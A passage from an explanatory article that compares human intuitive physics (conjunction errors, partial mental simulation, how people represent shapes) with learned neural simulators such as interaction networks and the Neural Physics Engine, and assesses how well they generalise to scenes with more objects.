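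In the test of order, 60 people watched the first two seconds of clips in which two separate chains of events unfolded, such as two balls rolling down different sets of ramps. They then said which ball would reach the ground first. On average they were right on 4.77 of 12 clips, which is worse than the six expected from guessing. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues had designed the clips to mislead, so the ball that finished second was usually faster, further along or less obstructed when the clip stopped. The score is therefore a poor measure of how often people make this error in ordinary life. It is still a problem for the IPE, because random noise would pull the score towards six, not below it. The full clips lasted about ten seconds, much longer than the second or two for which Ullman and colleagues expect a mental engine to predict well, and people may have judged by which ball seemed to be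 ahead instead of simulating the outcome.

The third error, the conjunction fallacy, is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. In a classic psychology problem, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda, and most judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

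*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, 2020) found the same error in judgements about moving objects. Sixty people watched short clips of a sphere falling towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards the sphere. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. People estimated the probability that the sphere would end up on the grass and, on another occasion, the probability that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. Their average answers were 37% for the first and 45% for the second.

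Counting simulated outcomes cannot produce this result. Suppose someone imagines ten runs, and in four of them the cannonball hits the sphere and the sphere lands on the grass. The count for the grass alone must be at least four, because it includes those runs. If people ran separate simulations for the two questions, chance would sometimes give the combined event the higher count, especially with only three to seven runs. But chance would not raise the average for the combined event above the average for the grass alone.

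Ludwin-Peery and colleagues then checked whether people had misread the question. They gave 180 people one of three wordings, including "How likely is it that both will happen", and the gap stayed at about 7 percentage points. Another 100 people saw different kinds of scene:

- Two balls flew towards a bucket, and the question added a collision between them. The gap was 10 points.
- One ball flew towards a tube, and the question added a bounce off a board behind it. The gap was 4 points.
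- A still picture showed a block tower, and the question added that a red block of unknown weight was heavy. The gap was 5 points.

*A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports the conjunction error in some new set-ups but not in others. The error also seems to be separate from the one people make in the Linda problem, because people who made large errors about Linda did not tend to make large errors about physics.

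In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (2021), Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues argue that the requirements of simulation conflict with what psychologists know about thinking in general. Davis and colleagues give the example of working memory, which can hold only a few items at a time, while simulating a tower requires keeping track of ten blocks. This is a good argument against a complete and exact simulation, but it has less force against one that leaves things out.

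### Simulating less of the scene

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, propose that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question. When asked "Will the sphere end up on the grass?", some people leave out the cannonball because the question doesn't mention it, and imagine the sphere dropping straight into the hole. They include the cannonball when asked "Will the cannonball hit the sphere, and the sphere end up on the grass?"

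Let *s* be the chance that someone includes the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it, and *h* the chance that the cannonball hits. Let *g*₁ be the chance that the sphere lands on the grass after a hit, and *g*₀ the chance that it does so otherwise. The model's two answers are:

Grass: *s* × [*h* × *g*₁ + (1 − *h*) × *g*₀] + (1 − *s*) × *g*₀

Hit and grass: *h* × *g*₁

Some invented values show how the error arises. Suppose the sphere starts above the hole, so *g*₀ is 0.05, while *h* is 0.8 and *g*₁ is 0.6. The answer for both a hit and landing on the grass is 48%. Someone who always includes the cannonball gives 49% for the grass alone, which is consistent. If *s* is 0.87, the average answer for the grass alone falls to 43%, which is an error because it is below the 48% for both events. If the sphere starts above the grass instead, with *g*₀ at 0.95, *g*₁ at 0.9, and *h* and *s*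 unchanged, the answers are 92% for the grass alone and 72% for both events, so there is no error.

Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 people and 15 scenes that varied the sphere's starting point and the cannonball's path. Across all the scenes, people rated the combined event about 6 points lower than the grass alone, as they should. In the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated it 9 points higher. The model's predicted gaps correlated at 0.91 with the gaps in people's ratings when *s* was 0.87. This value of *s* could mean that 87% of people always included the cannonball, that everyone included it 87% of the time, or some mixture of the two.

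The model succeeds in explaining both why the error occurs and where it appears, but it doesn't run a physics engine. Bass and colleagues asked the same people for *h*, *g*₁ and *g*₀ and put their answers into the equations, so the experiment tests how people combine these judgements, not how they make them. At two of the five starting points, people made the error on average even though the model predicted little or none.

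Bass and colleagues did not test the other scenes from *Broken Physics*. Their idea could extend to the single ball if people forget the board when the question doesn't mention it. The tower is harder to explain this way, because the added detail is the weight of a block that people have to simulate anyway. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues suggest that people might instead run several simulations but combine the results in a biased way.

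Chen and colleagues (2023) make a related proposal, that people save effort by building a representation of an object only when the simulation requires it. This might help explain why someone can predict a tower's fall but can't say which blocks were in it.

People may also simplify the objects they do include. Games and simulators often draw an object with a detailed shape but compute its collisions with a rougher "body". Ullman and colleagues suggest that infants do something similar. An engine that replaces an L-shaped block with the box around it will wrongly predict that a ledge can support the block when most of its weight is past the edge. Infants younger than about twelve and a half months seem to expect the same.

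Yichen Li and colleagues (2023) found signs that adults represent objects as rough bodies. *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) builds on their experiment. In each of Li's videos, one irregular shape moved towards another, which vanished before they met, and 178 people pressed a key when they thought the shapes had touched. They pressed about 31 milliseconds earlier when the side facing the collision had a hollow than when it bulged outwards, although the true collision times were the same. In another experiment, 50 people were worse at noticing a small addition to a shape when the addition was inside a hollow. Both results fit the idea that people partly fill in hollows.

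People seem to simplify shapes by filling them in slightly, but much less than a standard robotics engine does. MuJoCo normally replaces a mesh with its convex hull, the shape wrapped tightly around it. Gizdov and colleagues calculated the effect they would see if people also used the convex hull, and it was more than 400 milliseconds larger than the effect they measured.

Gizdov and colleagues then asked whether computer-vision networks develop similar bodies. They trained 16 networks to mark which pixels belong to an object, moved the resulting outlines at the true speeds, and recorded when the outlines touched. The networks filled hollows more than people do early in training and less by the end. They matched people best in between, and larger networks reached that point sooner.

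This match is limited evidence that the network represents shapes as people do, because a network whose effect starts above the human value and ends below it has to come close to that value on the way. A standard image-processing operation that fills small gaps, with one setting fitted to the human data, also came within 1.6 milliseconds of the human effect, closer than most of the networks. Gizdov and colleagues say that agreement on the average effect doesn't make the representations identical. Their result still shows that a network can become more accurate about shapes while becoming less like people.

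### What "the way people do" can mean

In its loosest sense, the phrase means that a network handles new scenes without further training, as people did with the bumped table. The network must handle a wide range of scenes, but it can use any method and need not be very accurate, since people were right about only two-thirds of the ten-block towers.

A stricter meaning is that the network gives the same pattern of answers as people, including the wrong ones. It should then rate the delicately balanced tower as one of the least stable. A learned simulator that closely imitates the Open Dynamics Engine and gets exact positions will predict that this tower stands, so it should fit people about as poorly as the version of the IPE without noise. A researcher could improve the fit by adding noise to the positions and running the network several times, but the improvement would come from the noise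 and not from anything the network had learned. The correlation of 0.92 is good evidence that people judge towers as if uncertain about the positions, but much weaker evidence about the engine that does the predicting, because any accurate engine with the same noise would give similar answers.

Matching people's inconsistencies is even harder. A predictor that answers every question by counting the same set of rollouts can't produce the conjunction fallacy, however much noise it has. To imitate people on the cannonball scenes, it would have to change what it simulates, or how it combines the runs, depending on the question. Researchers can test for this only if they ask people and the network more than one question about each scene.

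People's predictions can depend on the task they are given. People who place a bucket to catch a falling pendulum weight and people who draw its path make conflicting predictions, so a network that produces one trajectory can match only one set of predictions. A claim that the network predicts the motion as people do has to specify which task the people were doing.

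## How a network learns rules from objects and their relations

A hand-coded engine can simulate any number of objects because its rules apply to one object or one pair at a time. An ordinary neural network takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input, so a network built for three balls has no place for a fourth. Even with three balls, it would have to learn separately how the first pushes the second and how the second pushes the third, because each pair occupies different positions in the list.

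In 2016 two groups designed networks that calculate how objects affect each other, one pair at a time. Battaglia and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the interaction network, and Chang and colleagues at MIT built the Neural Physics Engine. In both, the designers fix how the calculation is organised, and the network learns the rules of motion through training.

### One step of the interaction network

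The user describes a scene as a set of objects and a set of relations. Every relation has a direction, from a sender to the receiver it influences. A spring between two masses counts as two relations because each mass acts on the other. A relation can include numbers, such as the stiffness of the spring. Two objects can also have more than one relation, such as a magnetic one and a rigid one.

The calculation has four stages:

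1. List the objects with their states, and the relations with their senders and receivers.
2. For each relation, compute an effect: *e* = *f*_R(sender, receiver, relation).
3. For each receiver, add up all the effects that point at it: *E* = Σ*e*.
4. For each object, compute its next velocity: *v*′ = *f*_O(object, *E*, outside influences).

Outside influences, such as the earth's gravity, act on each object separately. The program then moves each object by its new velocity times the length of the time step, which gives the next state.

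Both *f*_R and *f*_O are small neural networks. In the version Battaglia and colleagues used for prediction, *f*_R has four hidden layers of 150 units and returns an effect of 50 numbers, while *f*_O has one hidden layer of 100 units and returns the horizontal and vertical velocity. The model applies the same *f*_R to every relation in the scene and the same *f*_O to every object.

### Three masses on springs, then four

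A chain of masses on a line shows how the stages work together. Masses A, B and C weigh 1 kg each and start at rest at 0, 1.2 and 2.1 m. Two springs, each with a rest length of 1 m and a stiffness of 10 N/m, join A to B and B to C. The time step is 0.01 s.

For this example a person can write the two functions by hand. Let *d* be the sender's position minus the receiver's. The spring law gives

*f*_R = 10 × (|*d*| − 1) × (the sign of *d*)

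and Newton's second law gives

*f*_O = old velocity + 0.01 × *E* / mass

The two springs make four relations:

| Sender → receiver | *d* | Spring | Effect on receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| B → A | +1.2 m | 0.2 m too long | +2 N |
| A → B | −1.2 m | 0.2 m too long | −2 N |
| C → B | +0.9 m | 0.1 m too short | −1 N |
| B → C | −0.9 m | 0.1 m too short | +1 N |

The two effects on the middle mass, B, add up to −3 N, so its velocity changes by −0.03 m/s and it starts to move left. A receives +2 N and C receives +1 N, so their velocities change by +0.02 and +0.01 m/s. After one step the masses are at 0.0002, 1.1997 and 2.1001 m.

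Joining a fourth mass, D, at 3.3 m, to C with another spring increases the number of relations from four to six. The new spring is stretched by 0.2 m, so D pulls C with +2 N and C pulls D with −2 N. The total force on C is now +1 + 2 = +3 N, and its velocity changes by +0.03 m/s. The results for A and B stay the same. Neither function has to change, because *f*_R takes one relation at a time and *f*_O takes one object and its total.

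Adding the effects together lets *f*_O work the same way however many neighbours an object has. If *f*_O received the separate effects as a list, it would need a longer input for C than for D, and the order of the list would matter even though the springs have no natural order. The total is a single input whether there is one effect or a hundred, and it doesn't depend on their order, since −2 − 1 equals −1 − 2. Battaglia and colleagues point out that any method of merging the effects must give the same result whatever their order or grouping, which rules out division, for example.

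### What training has to find

A real interaction network starts with random numbers and has to learn the spring law from data. For each kind of system, Battaglia and colleagues simulated 2,000 scenes of 1,000 steps and drew a million training examples from them. Each example pairs a state with the velocities one step later. Training repeatedly compares the predicted velocities with the recorded ones and adjusts *f*_R and *f*_O slightly to reduce the squared error. The spring law in the example has only two constants, but the learned *f*_R has more than 75,000 adjustable numbers, which training has to set so that *f*_R approximates the law.

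Every relation uses the same function, *f*_R, so a single recorded step provides many training examples for it. Six bodies that attract one another, for instance, provide 6 × 5 = 30, one for each relation.

Collisions are harder to learn than gravity. In the scenes with bouncing balls, the list contains a relation between every pair of objects, but each ball collides in less than 1% of the steps. The network has to learn that these relations have no effect until the objects touch. It also has to learn from the data that walls stay still. A wall is represented as an object whose inverse mass (one divided by the mass) is zero, and fixed objects could drift over a long rollout. They drifted less when Battaglia and colleagues added small errors to a fifth of the inputs early in training, so that the network was also trained on slightly wrong states.

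The training examples don't include forces. If *f*_R returned twice the true force and *f*_O halved it, the predictions would be the same, and the two functions could divide the calculation in much stranger ways. So the effect that *f*_R returns need not be a force, even if the network predicts well.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, tested this by training several versions of a similar network on particles whose forces they knew. They measured how closely each version's effects matched a weighted combination of the true force's components, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. For springs in two dimensions, a network with 100 numbers per effect scored 0.03. A narrower network with only two numbers per effect, as many as the force has components, scored 1.00. So did a network with 100 numbers and a penalty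 that pushed most of them towards zero. But the penalty failed with electrically charged particles, where the network trained with it scored 0.004, compared with 0.95 for the narrower network.

They then used a program to search for short formulas that fit the effects of the penalised spring network. It found (0.60Δ*x* + 1.36Δ*y*)(1 − 1/*r*), slightly rounded, where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the separations along each axis and *r* is the distance. This is the spring law for a rest length of 1, measured along one slanted direction. The match is good evidence that a network can learn a force law as a separate, reusable part. It doesn't show that every accurate network has done so, and the 50-number effects of the original interaction network could easily encode something other than a force law.

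### The Neural Physics Engine

Chang and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same design. Their network predicts the motion of one ball at a time, called the focus object. For each nearby object, an encoder takes the focus object and that neighbour as input and summarises how the neighbour affects the focus object. The network adds up these summaries, and a decoder combines the total with the focus object's own past state to predict how much its velocity will change. The encoder corresponds to *f*_R and the decoder to *f*_O.

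Interaction networks and the Neural Physics Engine differ mainly in how they determine which objects interact. The user gives an interaction network a list of relations, whereas the Neural Physics Engine applies a neighbourhood mask that keeps only the objects within a certain distance of the focus object. Chang and colleagues compare this to the broad phase of a hand-coded engine, the quick first pass that discards pairs too far apart to touch. The encoder and decoder then serve as the narrow phase, determining whether the remaining pairs collide and what happens if they do.

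The mask works best when it reaches 3 to 5 ball radii from the centre of the focus ball, because of how fast the balls move. Two balls touch when their centres are 2 radii apart, and the fastest balls in these scenes travel one radius per time step. Two balls moving head-on can therefore close a gap of 2 radii in one step, so any pair that will touch by the next step has centres at most 4 radii apart now. A much smaller mask would hide balls that are about to hit the focus ball. If the mask were much larger, the network might find false patterns in balls that can't yet affect the focus ball. Without any mask, the error was about ten times as large.

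This reasoning holds only for objects that affect each other by touching. Chang and colleagues set gravity, friction and forces at a distance to zero in all their experiments. A mask of 4 radii would be useless for planets. It would also work poorly for a tangled string, where two masses can be close without a spring between them. An interaction network avoids this problem because the user lists which masses the springs join.

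The list of relations grows quickly when the user doesn't know which objects will interact, as with bouncing balls, because the safe choice is to list every ordered pair. That makes 30 relations for 6 objects, 132 for 12 and 72,630 for 270. *Unsupervised Learning of Latent Physical Properties Using Perception-Prediction Networks* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2018) notes that this growth makes interaction networks impractical for very large scenes, and suggests using neighbourhoods like those of the Neural Physics Engine.

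The list also matters for judging claims that a network generalises to new arrangements. When an interaction network simulates a string longer than any in its training data, someone has already listed what is attached to what, whereas a person looking at the string has to work this out by sight.

### What the designers fixed and what the network learned

Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive bias for the assumptions that a learning method carries before it meets any data. The two designs share most of theirs:

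| Part of the prediction | Interaction network | Neural Physics Engine |
|---|---|---|
| What the objects are, and their states | User supplies | User supplies |
| Which pairs may interact | User supplies | Designers fix, by distance |
| One rule for all pairs, one for all objects | Designers fix | Designers fix |
| Effects add up | Designers fix | Designers fix |
| How one object affects another | Network learns | Network learns |
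| How the total effect changes the velocity | Network learns | Network learns |
| How velocity changes position | Designers fix | Designers fix |

The interaction network is also designed so that its velocity predictions don't depend on absolute position. *f*_R receives the difference between the sender's and the receiver's positions, and *f*_O receives the object's velocity but not its position, so moving the whole spring chain 100 m to the right would not change any predicted velocity. Chang and colleagues made their network predict velocities for a similar reason, since a network that predicts positions can memorise the room it was trained in.

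The researchers built the ability to accept a fourth mass into both networks, much as a programmer writing a collision formula builds it into a hand-coded engine. The networks learn the content of the rules, and only a test can show whether those rules are accurate for the fourth mass.

The states include properties that nobody can see directly, such as mass. The user normally supplies these to both networks, as with a hand-coded engine. Zheng and colleagues removed this requirement by adding a second interaction network that takes 50 frames of motion as input and produces 15 numbers describing each object. For balls that bounce without losing energy, the main pattern in those numbers accounted for 94% of the variation in the logarithm of mass, although the training examples did not include the masses.

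Several familiar physical laws are not built into the network. In *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, Jespersen (2026) describes one layer of such a network as a learnable force law followed by a single step of motion, but stresses that being unaffected by the order of objects does not make the network unaffected by rotation. An interaction network that has learned how a horizontal spring pulls must still learn how a vertical one does. A designer can build rotational symmetry into the network, supply only inputs that rotation leaves unchanged, such as distances, or train on many rotated copies of each scene. According to Jespersen, training on rotated copies is often the easiest option to set up but does not guarantee that the network will handle rotation correctly.

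A learned *f*_R also doesn't have to make A's effect on B equal and opposite to B's effect on A. The effects in the spring chain have this symmetry because the hand-written spring law has it. A learned *f*_R computes the two effects separately, so they may not quite cancel, and the chain would then gain or lose momentum without any outside force.

Not building a physical law into a model can also be an advantage. *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023) describes a model that learned pairwise forces from five laboratory experiments on particles in an electrically charged gas. The model allowed the forces that two particles exert on each other to differ. For nearly identical particles, the learned forces differed when the particles were at different heights and matched when they were at the same height, as physicists expect. A model with equal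 and opposite forces built in could not have learned this difference.

The simulated tests of 2016 matched the network's built-in assumptions better. Battaglia and colleagues produced the training data with their own engine, which calculates a force for each interaction, applies the forces to each object, and updates velocities and then positions. Their network is organised in almost exactly the same way. Success on such data shows that the network can fill in the missing rules when its assumptions are right, but it is much weaker evidence about objects for which those assumptions are wrong.

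### When a new scene gives the network familiar inputs

Chang and colleagues say their network can handle new scenes because its design makes the test inputs resemble the training inputs. For example, adding D to the spring chain makes a four-mass chain that is new to the network. But to compute the effect of D on C, *f*_R uses a separation of +1.2 m, the same input it had for the effect of B on A.

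The same idea applies to rooms with unfamiliar layouts. Chang and colleagues built walls and obstacles out of small fixed objects, so a ball near a new obstacle still interacts with a few small objects at familiar distances. A room could contain 33 objects, but a ball never had more than 12 within its mask.

This account works better for the function that handles pairs than for the one that handles totals. In a crowded scene, every pair may be familiar while their sum is larger than any in training. The mask limits the number of neighbours but may not keep it within the training range. The largest training scenes had five balls, so a ball had at most four neighbours. In a tightly packed cluster, it would have 12 within 3.5 radii, the mask distance that Chang and colleagues used for their results. Such packing was unlikely in their boxes, where eight balls cover only about a fifth of the area.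 Success with eight balls in such a box is therefore weak evidence that the network would succeed in a full box.

Without a mask, the totals grow as objects are added. *Size Generalization for Resource Allocation with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) shows that both the average and the spread of such a sum increase with the number of terms. Each body receives 5 effects in a six-body gravity scene and 11 in a twelve-body scene. If the effects were independent and had the same distribution, the average total would be 2.2 times as large in the twelve-body scene, and its standard deviation about 1.5 times as large.

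A network's response to an unusually large total depends on how it extrapolates beyond its training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks made of the same kind of unit as *f*_R and *f*_O. They found that outside the training range, the networks' predictions quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks and observed it in many others.

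A straight line suits *f*_O fairly well because, for an object of a given mass, the change in velocity is proportional to the total force, though the line may not have the right slope. A straight line suits *f*_R badly when the force law is curved. Gravity, for example, weakens with the square of the distance, so a straight line can't match it for pairs much closer together or further apart than those in training. Xu and colleagues suggest building the curved part of the law into the network's inputs or structure. Someone must then know the law's form in advance, which leaves the network less to learn.

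Averaging the effects usually gets the physics wrong, although it would keep the totals in range. In the three-mass chain, the force on B is −3 N but its average effect is −1.5 N, while for A both are +2 N. *f*_O would have to double B's average but not A's, without knowing how many springs each mass has. Jespersen therefore recommends starting with a sum, and using the average only when the number of neighbours varies for reasons unrelated to the physics or is much larger in use than in training.

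Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, treat this choice more generally. A network that accepts inputs of any size may not perform well on all of them. For its performance to carry over, they require it to give matching answers to equivalent problems of different sizes, where the task determines which problems are equivalent. Adding a distant object that exerts no force should not change the result, but it does if the network averages over objects instead of summing. Duplicating every neighbour should double the force, but it leaves an average unchanged.

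Even when all the inputs stay in range, a network trained on a single number of objects can learn a rule that works only for that number. Suppose *f*_R adds a spurious 1 N to every effect and *f*_O subtracts 5 N from every total. With six bodies, each total contains five effects, so the errors cancel and nothing in the data would reveal the fault. With twelve bodies, each total is 11 N too high, *f*_O still subtracts 5 N, and the force on every body is wrong by 6 N.

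*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) proves that something similar happens in an even simpler task, counting the links in a graph. There is a rule that works for graphs of every size, but a one-layer network trained on graphs with too little variety almost surely learns a different one. The standard methods for favouring simpler solutions don't generally lead to the right rule either.

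Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, show what would rule out such faults. Suppose the network is right for any number of senders. If sender A alone produces force *F*_A and sender B alone produces *F*_B, then, leaving the object's own state aside,

*f*_O(*e*_A + *e*_B) = *F*_A + *F*_B = *f*_O(*e*_A) + *f*_O(*e*_B)

A function with this property has to be linear. If an effect also has exactly as many components as a force, it must be the true force, apart from a fixed rotation, stretch or similar change of axes. *SymTorch* (2026) repeats the derivation with the same condition. But training on six bodies doesn't require the network to be right for one or two senders, so it doesn't guarantee the derivation's starting assumption.

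The problem is worse when each effect contains many numbers. *f*_R could then simply pass on each sender's mass and position, leaving *f*_O to compute the forces from the mixture, but this method may fail as soon as another body is added. Cranmer and colleagues trained networks on four or six bodies in three dimensions and tested them on more. The error rose steeply when effects had more than three numbers, and much less when they had two or three. The researchers presume that the networks with larger effects had split the force law between the two functions, but they did not inspect those networks to confirm it.

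A penalty on large effects would also discourage the spurious 1 N in the example. Battaglia and colleagues found that such a penalty improved their predictions for different numbers of objects, and Zheng and colleagues call it crucial. Varying the number of senders in the training data also helps. Chang and colleagues trained on three, four and five balls together, and the number of balls inside the mask changes as they move. A string has masses with one spring and masses with two. But in the six-body gravity scenes, every body always has five senders.

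Some contacts aren't a sum of separate pairwise effects. When a moving ball hits the first of two resting balls that touch, the last ball's motion depends on all three, so no single pair is enough to predict it. If the total has enough dimensions, *f*_O might reconstruct the arrangement from it, but that method is fragile and fails with more bodies. Later graph networks, such as the one by Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, pass effects between objects several times within each time step, so a push can travel along a row of touching objects.

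## Testing a learned simulator on new numbers and arrangements

A network that applies one rule to every pair of objects can accept a fourth mass or a twelfth planet, but it may still predict their motion badly. To test this, researchers train it on scenes of one size, then measure its errors on smaller and larger scenes without further training. The interaction network of Battaglia and colleagues had a mean squared error of 0.25 on scenes of six bodies that attract one another and 7.8 on scenes of twelve, about 31 times as large. This increase alone doesn't show that the network failed to generalise, because twelve-body scenes are harder for any predictor. Two more scores show how much the added difficulty matters.

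### Two comparisons for every score

A constant-velocity guess assumes that every object keeps its current velocity, so its error measures how much velocities change from one step to the next. This baseline is needed because a low error might only mean that little happened in the scene. The baseline's error was 82 with six bodies and 166 with twelve. The interaction network's error was 99.7% lower in the familiar six-body scenes and 95% lower in the twelve-body ones.

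The other comparison is with a network of the same design trained on twelve-body scenes. Because this network was trained on the same number of bodies, its error reflects how hard the scenes are for this design. Its error was 5.2, 21 times the six-body error, and the error of the network trained on six bodies was only 1.5 times as high as that. Most of the 31-fold rise therefore comes from the difficulty of the scenes.

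This comparison also shows that going from six bouncing balls to three did no measurable harm. A network trained on six balls had an error of 0.0053 on three, the same as a network trained on three. Without the comparison, the first network's lower error on six balls, 0.0020, might suggest that it had learned something peculiar to six, since three balls ought to be easier.

### The interaction network's results

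Battaglia and colleagues trained one network on six bodies, one on six balls, and one on strings of 15 masses with one end fixed. The table shows each network's mean squared error in predicting velocity one step ahead on other scenes of the same kind.

| Test scene | Constant velocity | Network trained on the test scene's size and layout | Network trained on the usual size and layout | Last score ÷ the one before |
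|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bodies | 45 | 0.21 | 0.052 | 0.25 |
| 12 bodies | 166 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 balls | 0.054 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 | 1.0 |
| 9 balls | 0.084 | 0.0019 | 0.004 | 2.1 |
| String of 5, one end fixed | 0.0080 | 0.0030 | 0.00052 | 0.17 |
| String of 30, one end fixed | 0.010 | 0.00066 | 0.00074 | 1.1 |
| String of 15, no end fixed | 0.020 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 1.4 |
| String of 15, both ends fixed | 0.012 | 0.00097 | 0.00097 | 1.0 |

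In every case the transferred network's error was at most a tenth of the constant-velocity error. In the worst case, with nine balls, its error was 2.1 times that of a network trained on nine. These are squared errors, so the typical velocity error was only about 1.5 times as large. A network whose rules worked only for six objects would have done far worse, so the scores are good evidence that the learned rules carry over to scenes with up to twice as many objects as in training.

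On three bodies and on the five-mass string, the transferred network did better than the one trained on the smaller scenes. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that larger scenes give a network more experience of how objects affect each other. A six-body example has five times as many relations as a three-body one, so it gives five times as much practice with the gravity rule. Likewise, a network trained on twelve bodies gets 4.4 times as much practice per example as one trained on six, which may explain part of its advantage on twelve bodies. A fairer comparison would train both networks on the same number of relations.

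The table gives a single figure for each test, with no range from repeated training runs, so a ratio of 1.1 could easily be chance. When Battaglia and colleagues measured these errors, they changed either the string's length or which ends were fixed, but not both. In other runs they changed both, using strings of 30 masses with neither end or both ends fixed. They provide only videos of these runs, in which the simulation looks right, and that is weaker evidence than a measured error.

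The baseline, an ordinary network, is missing from the table because it can't accept a different number of objects. The table therefore can't show whether the interaction network generalises better than other designs that accept any number of objects.

### The Neural Physics Engine's results

Chang and colleagues made that comparison by running two other networks on the data from their ball worlds. Each lacks one part of the Neural Physics Engine's design, and both can accept any number of balls.

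The No-Pairwise network summarises each neighbour without using any information about the ball whose motion it has to predict, then adds up the summaries and brings in that ball. The other baseline is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a list one item at a time and keeps a running summary. It processes the neighbours in random order and then the ball itself, so it has no separate calculation for each pair.

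These are the mean squared errors in velocity predicted one step ahead, averaged over three training runs. They are in ten-thousandths, with velocity scaled so that the top speed is 1. The last column is the Neural Physics Engine's error divided by the number of other balls in the box.

| Balls | Neural Physics Engine | No-Pairwise | LSTM | Neural Physics Engine, per other ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
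| 3 (trained) | 1.65 | 5.84 | 17.8 | 0.83 |
| 4 (trained) | 2.37 | 11.7 | 22.4 | 0.79 |
| 5 (trained) | 3.07 | 19.4 | 28.4 | 0.77 |
| 6 (new) | 4.07 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 0.81 |
| 7 (new) | 4.95 | 38.9 | 50.9 | 0.83 |
| 8 (new) | 5.99 | 50.9 | 69.4 | 0.86 |

The Neural Physics Engine's error nearly doubles between five balls and eight. But it also nearly doubles between three balls and five, a range covered by the training data, and there is no jump at six. The reason may simply be that more balls mean more collisions. The box stays the same size, so a ball should hit other balls roughly in proportion to how many there are. The error per other ball, shown in the last column, hardly changes, as it would if the network handled each collision about equally well. This argument is rough because it ignores bounces off the walls. It also holds less well when the balls' masses differ by up to 25 times,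 where the error per other ball rises by 30% between five balls and eight.

A network trained on eight balls would have tested this explanation directly, but Chang and colleagues didn't report one. Their only such comparison is for four balls, where a network trained only on four scored 2.47 and the one trained on three to five scored 2.37.

Accepting any number of objects doesn't by itself make a network's predictions accurate. The No-Pairwise network's error is 3.5 times that of the Neural Physics Engine on three balls and 8.5 times on eight. Since the two designs are otherwise the same, this is good evidence that calculating effects pair by pair helps, and that it helps more as the number of balls increases. The LSTM's error is 11 or 12 times the Neural Physics Engine's on both three and eight balls, so its main problem is that it is inaccurate in general, even with familiar numbers of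 balls.

### Rooms with obstacles, and guessing a ball's mass

In the tests with different rooms, each room held two balls. The Neural Physics Engine had trained on rectangular and L-shaped rooms, and its errors there, in the same units, were 3.3 and 7.1. In rooms of new shapes, its error was 8.2 with a jutting wall and 16 with freestanding obstacles.

On a poster about the work, Chang and colleagues describe their network as invariant to the layout and conclude that the two baselines had memorised the walls of the training rooms. The baselines' balls overlap the internal obstacles in the videos, which supports the point about memorising, but the scores don't support invariance. Error rose 2.3 times between the L-shaped rooms and the freestanding obstacles for both the Neural Physics Engine and the No-Pairwise network. The Neural Physics Engine was about four times as accurate as the No-Pairwise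 network in both settings, which is clearer evidence that it is more accurate in every room than that it generalises better. Nobody trained a network on the obstacle rooms, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from harder scenes.

The mass test used the network to infer a ball's mass from its motion. Each ball had a mass of 1, 5 or 25. For one ball in a collision, Chang and colleagues tried all three values as the input and kept the one whose predicted velocity was closest to the true one. The Neural Physics Engine picked the right mass about 90% of the time, and did about as well with six to eight balls as with the numbers it was trained on. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the LSTM did only slightly better.

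This shows that the network uses mass in roughly the right way, but the test is coarse. Suppose a ball moving at 2 m/s hits a resting ball of mass 5 head-on and no energy is lost. The moving ball rebounds at 1.33 m/s if its mass is 1, stops if its mass is 5, and continues forward at 1.33 m/s if its mass is 25. These outcomes differ so much that a fairly inaccurate network could still choose the correct mass. Better mass inference also doesn't guarantee better prediction. A version of the Neural Physics Engine without the neighbourhood mask inferred mass better than the LSTM but predicted motion no better.

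### Small one-step errors and large drifts

All the scores so far are for a single step, but a simulator's users usually want a rollout. Two networks with the same one-step mean squared error can drift by very different amounts. Suppose each makes an error of 0.001 m/s in a ball's velocity at every step, and each step lasts a millisecond. If the errors always point the same way, the ball is half a metre out of place after 1,000 steps. If they are as likely to be positive as negative, it is typically about 2 cm out.

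*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that, across 57 trained models, a lower one-step error tended to go with a higher error after 100 steps (rank correlation −0.50). Among compressed copies of a single model, the correlation was +0.89. One-step scores may therefore be suitable for comparing close variants of one network, but not networks trained in different ways. The models trained only to predict one step ahead had the best one-step scores and the worst long predictions. Both of the 2016 networks also learned from single steps, but the −0.50 comes from an exploratory analysis of one robot simulator, so other systems may behave differently.

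Errors that eventually die away can grow first. Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, identify this growth as a cause of drift in learned simulators. Suppose a network tracks two quantities. At each step, the error in each is halved, but twice the second quantity's previous error is also added to the first's. An error of 1 in the second quantity then produces an error of 2 in the first after one step, and the first error stays at 2 for another step before shrinking. In a long rollout, the enlarged error may take the network into states that were absent from its training data. Pervez and Locatello trained networks to avoid this amplification, and the networks stayed stable for thousands of steps after training on a few hundred.

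### When every prediction diverges

Long rollouts are hard to use as a test because gravitating bodies and colliding balls are chaotic, so tiny differences grow until the outcomes are unrelated. If each collision multiplied an error in position by ten, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre would reach a metre after six collisions. A network 100 times more accurate would take only two more collisions to become equally wrong. The error can't exceed the size of the box, so good and bad networks eventually get similar scores.

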